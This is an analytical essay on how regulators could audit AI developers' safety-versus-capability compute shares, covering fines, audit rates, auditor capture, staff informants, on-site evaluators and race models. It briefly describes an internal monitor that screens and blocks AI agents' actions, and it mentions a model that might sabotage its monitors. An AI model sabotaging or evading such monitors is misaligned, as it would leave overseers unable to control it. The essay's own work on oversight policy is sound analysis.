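
The margins of error for the three companies overlap or nearly do, and Finke counts a front-page blog post and an index entry equally. Readers of the cross-posted version pointed out that the count missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog and that DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to language models.

A serious objection to estimating a developer's safety effort from its published papers is that developers rarely publish research that improves their best models. Suppose 10 percent of a developer's research is about safety, and it publishes 80 percent of its safety work but only 20 percent of its capability work. Safety then makes up 31 percent of its papers. If the developer starts publishing only 10 percent of its capability work, that share rises to 47 percent, even though its research hasn't changed.

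Job postings have a similar weakness. They show whom a developer hopes to hire, but not whether it fills the post, whether the new person replaces someone who left, or what that person works on a year later. If a developer suddenly stopped advertising safety jobs, the overseer would still have reason to ask why.

Safety indices are broader but depend heavily on what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, grades developers partly on their own answers to a 34-question survey. The form in *FLI Index 2025 Winter Anthropic* (2025) asks companies to leave out confidential information because the institute plans to publish the answers in full. A developer that treats its compute split as confidential will therefore leave it out.

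| Evidence | Total budget | Split between safety and capability | Quality of safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sample week | No | Roughly, for research compute | No |
| Anthropic's registration statement | Yes, in dollars | No, only paying customers against the rest | No |
| Epoch AI's estimates | Roughly | No | No |
| Counts of papers | No | Weakly, with a bias towards safety | Only if someone reads them |
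| Job postings and staff profiles | Roughly, for staff | Weakly | No |
| Safety indices | No | Only what companies disclose | Indirectly, through policies and practices |

### What metering can verify

Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). This is true of the amount of compute. A cluster of 100,000 chips supplies 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the developer logs only 60 million, an auditor can ask what happened to the other 12 million. The auditor can also check electricity bills and cloud invoices, but none of this helps with a data centre the auditor doesn't know about.

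Metering can also distinguish much of training from inference. Gan cites research finding that cloud providers can tell the two apart, and that monitoring chips can verify compliance with rules on large training runs. A large training run typically keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, constantly exchanging data. Serving customers involves many short, separate jobs, and the load follows the customers' working day. The distinction is less clear than it used to be, because some training methods use inference to produce huge numbers of answers and train the model on their scores.

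Safety and capability research can look identical in records of compute and staff time. One team might train a model to admit when it doesn't know something, while another trains the same model to solve harder maths problems. Both jobs could use the same chips for the same time in the same pattern. To tell them apart, an auditor has to look at the data and the code, and perhaps ask what the developer plans to do with the result. Even that won't settle how to classify a job that serves both purposes.

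Larsen and Dean propose a log that would partly do this. For each job, the developer would record the chip-hours, the type of chip, the user, the model and the data or code involved. The developer would then classify each job as capability work or not and publish the totals. Larsen and Dean think the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They argue that additional audit measures could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the error would be tolerable for checking whether capability research had fallen from 64 percent to 19 percent, but it is larger than the whole safety share in Gan's full-speed division.

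An auditor can estimate safety's share of research compute without examining every job. If the true share is 20 percent, a random sample of 400 jobs, drawn in proportion to their chip-hours, would usually give an estimate within 4 percentage points, assuming the auditor classifies every sampled job correctly. A larger sample would reduce sampling error but wouldn't correct for misclassified jobs.

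Staff time is not recorded automatically. A developer could ask researchers to fill in timesheets, but the hours would be as easy to relabel as compute. An auditor would probably learn more by contacting randomly chosen researchers at unannounced times and asking what they had worked on that day.

AI agents could make this easier, because someone usually has to give them written instructions. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to Soni. A monitoring system screened each action before the agent carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. These systems look for unsafe behaviour, not relabelling, but an auditor could sample the same transcripts to see what people had asked the agents to do. Somebody would still have to read the transcripts, and Business Today reports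 that only about 50 high-priority cases a week reach Anthropic's human reviewers.

### How often to audit

In the 100-unit example, the overseer requires 20 units of safety work, and the developer can pretend to comply by relabelling 10 units of capability work. A budget of B units is worth √(10B) to the developer if it can divide the budget freely, so 100 units are worth √1000, or 31.62. If the developer complies, it gets 31.30, the same as if it lost 2 units and could divide the remaining 98 freely.

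Suppose the overseer audits with probability q, an auditor recognises relabelled work with probability d, and the fine is F units of budget. A developer that relabels can expect

(1 − qd)√1000 + qd√(10(100 − F))

It complies if this is no more than √980, its value from complying. The lowest audit rate that deters it is therefore

q = (√1000 − √980) / (d × (√1000 − √(10(100 − F))))

| Fine, in units | Audit rate needed if auditors always recognise relabelling | Audit rate needed if they recognise it half the time |
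|---|---|---|
| 1 | No rate is enough | No rate is enough |
| 2 | 100% | No rate is enough |
| 5 | 40% | 79% |
| 10 | 20% | 39% |
| 20 | 10% | 19% |
| 50 | 3% | 7% |

A fine below 2 units never deters relabelling, because a developer gains more by relabelling than it loses, even if it is certain to be fined. If auditors recognise relabelling only half the time, the fine must be at least 4 units.

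According to Anthropic's accounts, about $6.5 billion of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Two percent of that is $130 million and 10 percent is $650 million. These figures give only a rough sense of scale, not estimates of the right fine, because the example's weights are invented. But a regulator whose largest penalty was a few million dollars would probably achieve little, even with excellent auditors.

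The overseer's gain from compliance is also worth 2 units of budget by its own weights, so auditing isn't worthwhile if its average cost is higher than that. At an audit rate of 20 percent, a single audit can cost up to 10 units, but at 39 percent it can cost only about 5. With better auditors, the overseer needs fewer audits and can therefore spend more on each.

The table assumes a fixed fine for any violation. Many regulators would prefer a fine that grows with the offence, but this makes small violations harder to deter. If the developer is fined 1 unit for each unit it relabels, and the fine comes out of its capability budget, it still relabels about 5 units when audited 20 percent of the time. To stop the relabelling altogether, the overseer would have to audit a third of the time or charge more per unit.

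### Mistakes and limits on fines

Auditors will sometimes accuse a developer that has complied, which weakens deterrence by making honesty less rewarding. Suppose the fine is 10 units and auditors recognise relabelling half the time. If they never accuse an honest developer, an audit rate of 39 percent is enough to deter relabelling. The required rate rises to about 50 percent if they wrongly accuse one in 10 honest developers and about 68 percent if they accuse one in five, and no audit rate is enough if they accuse three in 10.

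With spillover, three in 10 is plausible. A strict auditor who treats every mixed project as relabelling will catch more cheating but also accuse more honest developers. It would help to let developers appeal to a second auditor, or ask for a ruling on a doubtful project before they start it.

Large fines make these mistakes more serious, and the developer's wealth limits how large a fine can be. A government may also be unwilling to ruin a company it depends on. If the largest believable fine is 5 units, auditors who recognise half of the relabelling have to inspect 79 percent of the time. A developer without enough cash for a larger fine could instead lose the use of its research chips. Losing them for about five weeks a year would cost it roughly as much as a fine of 10 units.

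*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies agreements in which only one side sees the outcome and the other can pay to check it. One solution is an ordinary loan, in which the lender examines the borrower's books only if the borrower says it can't repay. The lender therefore checks only the claim that a dishonest borrower would want to make. With a minimum safety share, a dishonest developer would want to claim that it had met the minimum, so the overseer would audit that claim. A developer that admits a shortfall can pay a known charge without an audit.

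*Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (Mookherjee and Png, 1989) shows that random inspections do better than fixed rules about whom to inspect, and that the inspector should reward people whose reports turn out to be true. In the example, a reward of 2 units for each clean audit would lower the necessary audit rate from 20 to about 16 percent, provided the auditors always recognise relabelling. If they sometimes miss it, some of the rewards go to people who cheated.

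### Auditors who depend on the developer

An auditor may recognise relabelled work and decide not to report it. A developer facing a fine of 10 units could bribe the auditor, since it would gain by paying anything less for silence. More likely, the auditor stays silent because it wants the developer to hire it again. If auditors recognise half of the relabelling and report half of what they recognise, the audit rate needed to deter the developer rises from 39 to 78 percent. If they report less than about two-fifths of what they recognise, even constant audits with a fine of 10 won't deter the developer.

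The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some of these factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and had someone else repeat a sample of the measurements. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

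An AI overseer could copy the random assignment and the central fund quite easily. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because two honest experts may disagree about whether a training experiment was safety research, while two honest people using the same instrument should get nearly the same pollution reading. The overseer could still have two teams independently classify the same sample of jobs. If they often disagreed, the overseer would need to clarify the definition before imposing fines.

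### Commitments, bills and evaluators on site

Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, promising to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models. Internal teams are to make sure the controls work, independent auditors are to assess the controls, and a board committee is to oversee the results. Gan points out that the accord sets no amount of compute for safety research. A company could therefore stop doing safety research and still pass an audit of its controls. The accord also has no penalties, so it corresponds to a fine of zero in the example, and only a developer's concern for its reputation could take the place of a fine.

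The SAFE AI Act, a proposal in the US Congress, would go much further. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to the news site Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). In early December 2026 the bill was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, as long as the whole period Gan's model covers.

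Anthropic has promised a voluntary version. It plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the 6 percent. thezvi notes that this is the only one of Amodei's proposed steps for slowing AI development that Anthropic will take without its rivals.

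Evaluators who work on site are always there, so q is close to 1, and a fine of about 4 units is enough even if they recognise relabelling only half the time. They will probably recognise it more often, because they can attend planning meetings and ask a researcher why an experiment needs so many chips. They are also the only outsiders in this account with a realistic chance of judging the quality of the work. But they share offices with the people they assess and may hope to work for the company later, so the overseer should rotate them.

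Access is less useful if the company controls what the evaluators can publish. METR spent months inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the evidence included models Anthropic hadn't released, so outsiders could not have produced the same estimate. But METR disclosed that the public version omitted some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk, and thezvi complains that Anthropic had removed the analysis of bottlenecks. Some of those details may be dangerous or commercially valuable, but a regulator could receive the full report and decide which parts to withhold from the public.

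### Staff as informants

A developer's own researchers know more than any auditor about whether capability work has been relabelled as safety work. Suppose 20 of them know of one such project, and each has a 5 percent chance of telling the overseer. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one tells is 64 percent. With a fine of 10 units, any chance of detection above 20 percent deters the developer, so it would comply even without audits.

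This protection disappears quickly when people become afraid to speak up, and a single dismissal can frighten everyone at once. If each person's chance of speaking up falls from 5 to 1 percent, the chance that anyone does falls to 18 percent, and relabelling becomes worthwhile again.

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October 2026. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking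 to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements which account is right. A company has to protect its secrets, and some of what a safety researcher knows would help an attacker or a rival. But the effect on informants depends on what their colleagues believe, and a researcher who isn't sure which conversations with an evaluator are allowed will probably avoid them all.

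The overseer can reduce that uncertainty in advance through an agreement with the developer. The agreement could name the evaluators staff may speak to, list the few kinds of information staff must withhold, and require an outside review before the developer dismisses anyone over such a conversation. Requiring managers to approve each conversation would defeat the purpose.

Staff who report on a developer have interests of their own, which can affect what they report. A safety team that wants more chips has a reason to understate what it receives, and a researcher who lost an argument about priorities may sincerely describe a reasonable decision as a broken promise. The overseer should treat a staff report as a reason to audit a particular project, and should fine the developer only if the logs and code support the report.

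## Allowing for rival developers

An audited safety minimum can stop a developer from passing off capability work as safety work. But it doesn't stop the developer from taking compute from customers to speed up its capability work, and a developer with close rivals has a strong reason to do that. A rule that would work well for a company without close rivals can therefore achieve less in a race.

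### Why rivals go too fast

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, extends his model of a single developer's compute to three competing developers, keeping the 50/5/45 division and the 75 percent risk at full speed. At the end, one developer wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value. Arriving early raises a developer's chance of winning, from one third with no lead to 55 percent with a one-year lead over two rivals who are tied. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all three.

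Suppose one of the three developers considers delaying by a month while the other two do not. It would lose 0.25 percent of its expected payoff because the payoff comes later, and another 2.5 percent because its chance of the prize falls. Its delay would also reduce the industry's cumulative hazard by only a third as much as a joint delay by all three. The developer therefore accepts the delay only if a joint delay would cut the hazard by at least about 0.083 (three times 0.0275). If all three wait together, nobody's chance of the prize changes, so the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the hazard by just 0.0025.

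Gan didn't measure how strongly the prize attracts developers. He set that strength so that three developers would choose a 50 percent research share, because without the prize they would choose 0.33 percent. The model therefore shows how much competition would have to matter to explain that pace, but it isn't evidence that competition matters that much. With a starting risk of 25 percent, a lone delay has to cut the hazard by only 0.017, though that is still about seven times the cut a joint delay needs.

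### What a safety minimum achieves in a race

Gan then requires every developer to put a larger share of compute into safety and lets them choose how much of the rest goes to capability research. The fifth column below, calculated from his formulas, gives the risk if research had stayed at 50 percent.

| Required safety share | Research share developers choose | Left for customers | Risk in the race | Risk with research held at 50% | Risk under a common limit on research |
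|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 45% | 75% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 31.1% | 67.5% | 65% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 0% | 53.6% | 46% | 4.1% |

Developers undo about a quarter of the risk reduction by going faster. Once a minimum makes safety knowledge grow faster, another month's delay removes less danger, so developers speed up until a month's delay is worth 0.083 again or they run out of compute. More productive safety research also leads them to speed up. If each month of it yields 25 percent more knowledge, racing developers raise their research share to 61 percent, and risk falls to 66 percent instead of 63.

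The common limit that looks far better than any safety minimum in the last column almost halts capability research. At the 5 percent safety share, it leaves 0.06 percent of compute for that research and stretches development from 18 months to 69 months. If the limit can delay the endpoint by no more than 12 months, the best research share is 7.7 percent and the risk is 47 percent. A 25 percent safety minimum with research held at 50 percent does about as well without any delay, though customers lose a good deal of service.

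In the race, all the extra compute comes from customers, who get none at the 25 percent minimum. No company that depends on revenue would choose that. Gan's developers do because their payoff counts only what they are worth at the end, so they gain nothing from serving customers along the way. Real developers need revenue to pay for chips, so they would probably take less compute from customers, and a safety minimum would then work better than in the table. But a developer might behave much as Gan describes if it had patient investors and was convinced that the winner would earn far more than anyone earns today.

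An overseer can block this response by capping capability research as well as setting a minimum for safety. The AI Futures Project's proposed minimum for customers would have the same effect.

A race also makes cheating more tempting. Suppose competition raises the developer's weight on capability in the 100-unit example from 3 to 4. Complying with the minimum of 20 is then as bad for the developer as losing 4.7 units of budget, up from 2. With a fine of 10 units and auditors who always recognise relabelling, the overseer has to audit 46 percent of the time instead of 20 percent.

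### More developers, more danger?

In Gan's model, the race is much slower with fewer developers. With two developers, each puts 11 percent of its compute into research, and the risk is 53 percent. With four or five, each puts in 95 percent, the maximum, and the risk is 81 percent. These figures assume that each new developer brings its own chips but that the industry's total hazard at a given research share stays the same. If each new developer adds its own hazard instead, research shares can fall as the number of developers grows, but total risk still rises in every case Gan tried, from one developer to five.

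*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more firms mean more risk, but it makes a different assumption, that the industry has a fixed pool of resources. Each firm splits its part of the pool between speed and safety as it tries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. As the number of firms grows, more of the pool goes to speed.

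When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected payoff for each of them. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, reports Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. Below the same critical number of firms, they can also lower the risk of catastrophe because firms spend some of them on safety, but above it they raise the risk.

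Polborn, one of the three, had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the effect of adding competitors. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) assumes that disaster follows if an unsafe activity passes an unknown threshold. All players end up at the same level of activity, and additional players make them less reckless. The danger comes from having any competitor at all. Players in that model choose how much of the unsafe activity to do. In the 2026 model, each firm also decides how much to take away from safety, which seems closer to the situation of a developer with a divided budget.

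An overseer should be careful about encouraging mergers on the basis of these results, because Gan's payoffs leave out what customers lose when they have fewer suppliers. It also matters whether a new developer adds chips to the industry or takes staff and rented chips from existing developers, because only the second case resembles a fixed pool.

### Making compute dearer or cheaper

A government can influence every developer at once through the price of compute. Whether a higher price makes a race safer depends on how quickly safety gets harder as models improve. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, analyse this with developers that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. For each developer,

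performance p = B × (performance compute)^β

odds of avoiding disaster = A × (safety compute)^α × p^(−θ)

Here A and B measure productivity, and α and β describe how well safety and performance scale with compute. A high θ means better models are much harder to make safe. Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies a developer's odds of avoiding disaster by 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, the odds fall by 29 percent if θ is 2 and rise by 19 percent if θ is 0.5. Identical developers become safer when compute gets more expensive only if θ is greater than α/β, which is 1 in this example. Jensen and colleagues checked this and their other results numerically for many parameter values but did not prove them in general.

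Nobody has measured θ for current models. Because a tax on all compute also makes safety research more expensive, we don't know whether it would shift the division toward safety or capability work. A charge on capability compute alone, or a match for safety compute, shifts the division in a known direction.

Giving one developer cheap compute has even less predictable effects. A small discount can reduce safety, because the developer spends much of it on performance and its rivals do less safety work to keep up. A large enough discount makes disaster very unlikely, because the rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can be careful without losing its lead. This second result holds because the winner's prize is fixed. A developer that also gained from performance itself would still have a reason to hurry.

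When one developer is more productive than the other, which one should get a moderate discount depends on θ. If every developer can cause a disaster and θ is low, the discount should go to the weaker one, because it would otherwise cut corners to catch up. If θ is moderately high, it should go to the stronger one, whose larger lead lets it spend more on safety. If θ is higher still, it is best to give no discount.

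Helping the more cautious developer, as many funders would prefer, works reliably if only the winner can cause a disaster and the other developer thinks safety is trivially easy. If the two differ only somewhat, the help can do harm. Jensen and colleagues also tried defining caution by how much damage a developer expects from a disaster, and found that helping the less cautious developer was often better. With a comfortable lead, that developer feels less pressure, while its cautious rival won't sacrifice much safety to catch up. A funder that gives one developer unrestricted chips should therefore consider how rivals respond as well as how that developer uses the chips.

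### When customers pay for accidents

In the models above, a disaster hits every developer. Most accidents are smaller, and the first to lose money may be a business that uses the AI, such as a travel agency whose chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice. In that case, competition can raise safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, one developer sells access to its AI to several competing businesses, each of which can pay for further safety training. A business with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take sales from its rivals.

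If five businesses sell moderately similar products and doubling safety training halves accident costs, each business aims for about 53 percent more safety training than would maximize the industry's combined profit. But the developer may do too little, because it recovers only part of the benefit through its fees. This analysis covers competition among customers and leaves out catastrophic risk, so it doesn't contradict Gan's result about competing developers.

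Requiring a minimum amount of safety training from developers can fail to raise total safety, because customers cut back their own by the same effective amount. Total safety rises only once the developer does more than the customers would have reached themselves. A subsidy should therefore go to the customers if they still do safety training of their own, and to the developer if they have stopped. This applies to faults that customers can fix, such as unqualified advice. They can't do much about a model that might sabotage its monitors.

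A minimum on the customers' side can go wrong in a different way. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) considers a developer that builds a general model and a specialist that adapts it. They share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product. In the simplest example, with an equal split, the developer brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5. Suppose a regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.49. The product already exceeds that level, so the rule looks harmless.

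But the developer now knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 or leave the market. It can skip safety work and leave it all to the specialist, which still makes a tiny profit. The developer's own profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.245, and the final product is slightly less safe than before the rule. Laufer and colleagues prove, under their assumptions about cost, that for any revenue split that gives both sides a share, some weak minimum has this effect.

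Requiring 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the specialist avoids the problem. Safety doubles, and with an equal split each side's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.25. Both would have wanted this agreement even without the regulator, but neither could trust the other to keep it.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds no backfiring, and in its model a minimum below what businesses already achieve has no effect. It says the results differ because Laufer and colleagues use a simpler cost function and don't model competition and bargaining directly. The order of events probably matters too. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the two sides agree on the split before the developer does its safety work, so the developer can cut that work without losing any of its share. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, they negotiate the fee afterwards, and a less safe AI model earns a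 lower fee. An overseer that regulates only the businesses using an AI model should therefore find out whether their contracts let them pay less for an unsafe one.

### Slowing down without an overseer

Developers might slow down on their own if each knew that the others would too. Gan is pessimistic about one developer slowing down alone. If one of the three developers in his model cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. Risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction if the same limit applied to all three. UChicago Harris reports a more hopeful finding from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, that rivals should slow down when one firm credibly commits to more safety.

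Part of the difference comes from the number of rivals and the size of the prize. In Gan's model, when one developer slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each developer is worth without it, where N is the number of developers. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. With two developers, any prize is large enough. With three, it must be more than 3 times what each is worth without it, and with four, more than 8 times.

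Gan's developers choose one research share and keep it, so they can't punish a rival that breaks a promise. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms watch each other and change how fast they develop capability at any time. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, while capability can advance at any speed up to 1. Both firms risk disaster once either firm's capability exceeds what safety knowledge can handle, and there is no risk before then.

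If both firms hold back to speed g, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that holds back while its rival races gives up (1 − g)α, because its restraint doesn't slow the rival. Those two amounts divide the possible outcomes, depending on the danger of racing, which Fudenberg and Koh express as a constant disaster rate:

- below (1 − g)(α − β), firms starting level can't sustain a lasting joint slowdown
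- between the two amounts, both racing and slowing down can last
- above (1 − g)α, slowing down can last and a race at all costs can't

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the dividing lines are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances faster, at g = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and firms slow down in response to much smaller dangers.

In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Both would prefer the slower path, but in one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that pauses for a while against a rival that never slows ends up 1.5 percent worse off. An overseer could help without setting a budget share, for instance by making each firm's pace public so that both know a sprint would start a race. The firms also have to start slowing early, because if capability is already far beyond what safety can handle, the leader loses so much by waiting that it keeps going.

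Cooperation is harder to sustain if a firm's internal models stay hidden for some time before release, because the firm can race unnoticed and build a lead that its rival's later response won't erase. In the example above, with a discount rate of 3, cooperation holds for delays of up to 0.2 units of time when the constant disaster rate is 0.7, and up to about 0.6 when it is 0.9. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside the companies could shorten the delay, so the on-site evaluators who check a safety minimum might also help rivals trust each other.

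Better safety research makes Gan's developers race harder and helps Fudenberg and Koh's firms cooperate, but it speeds up development in both models. Fudenberg and Koh's cooperating firms advance exactly as fast as safety does and face no danger at that speed. In Gan's model no speed is completely safe, so going faster always offsets some of the gain in safety.

Publishing research could remove much of the reason to race. If all of Gan's developers published every capability finding immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace of the common limit. Publishing only safety research, as the AI Futures Project proposes, wouldn't have this effect, because developers would still compete on the capability work they kept private. In practice, publication would also be delayed and would help foreign rivals.

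### Telling the cases apart

An overseer can test most of the assumptions behind these disagreements, at least roughly.

| Question | What to look at | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Do developers meet a safety minimum by cutting service to customers? | Research and customer shares before and after the rule, and tighter usage limits | Cap capability research too |
| Does releasing first win customers for good? | How many customers switch when a rival brings out a better model | Expect little from one developer's restraint, and bind them all |
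| Is safety getting harder faster than budgets grow? | Compute needed to bring each new model to the same standard | Avoid general discounts on compute |
| Can a developer leave safety work to its customers? | Contracts, liability, and who does the testing | Set minimums for both |
| Do internal models run far ahead of released ones? | Time from first internal use to release | Put evaluators inside before relying on voluntary restraint |

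The second question is the hardest because developers respond to what they think winning is worth. A company that raises money by promising to dominate the market may race even if customers can easily switch to a rival.

OpenAI's pause in frontier training and Anthropic's delay of its next model, both in 2026, offer a more direct test. If rivals brought their own training runs forward in response, that would suggest a race in which one developer's restraint achieves little. If they slowed as well, a joint limit might need less enforcement than Gan's figures imply. The overseer would have to see how rivals' research compute changed in the weeks after each announcement, because companies plan release dates months ahead and those dates alone wouldn't show how rivals responded.
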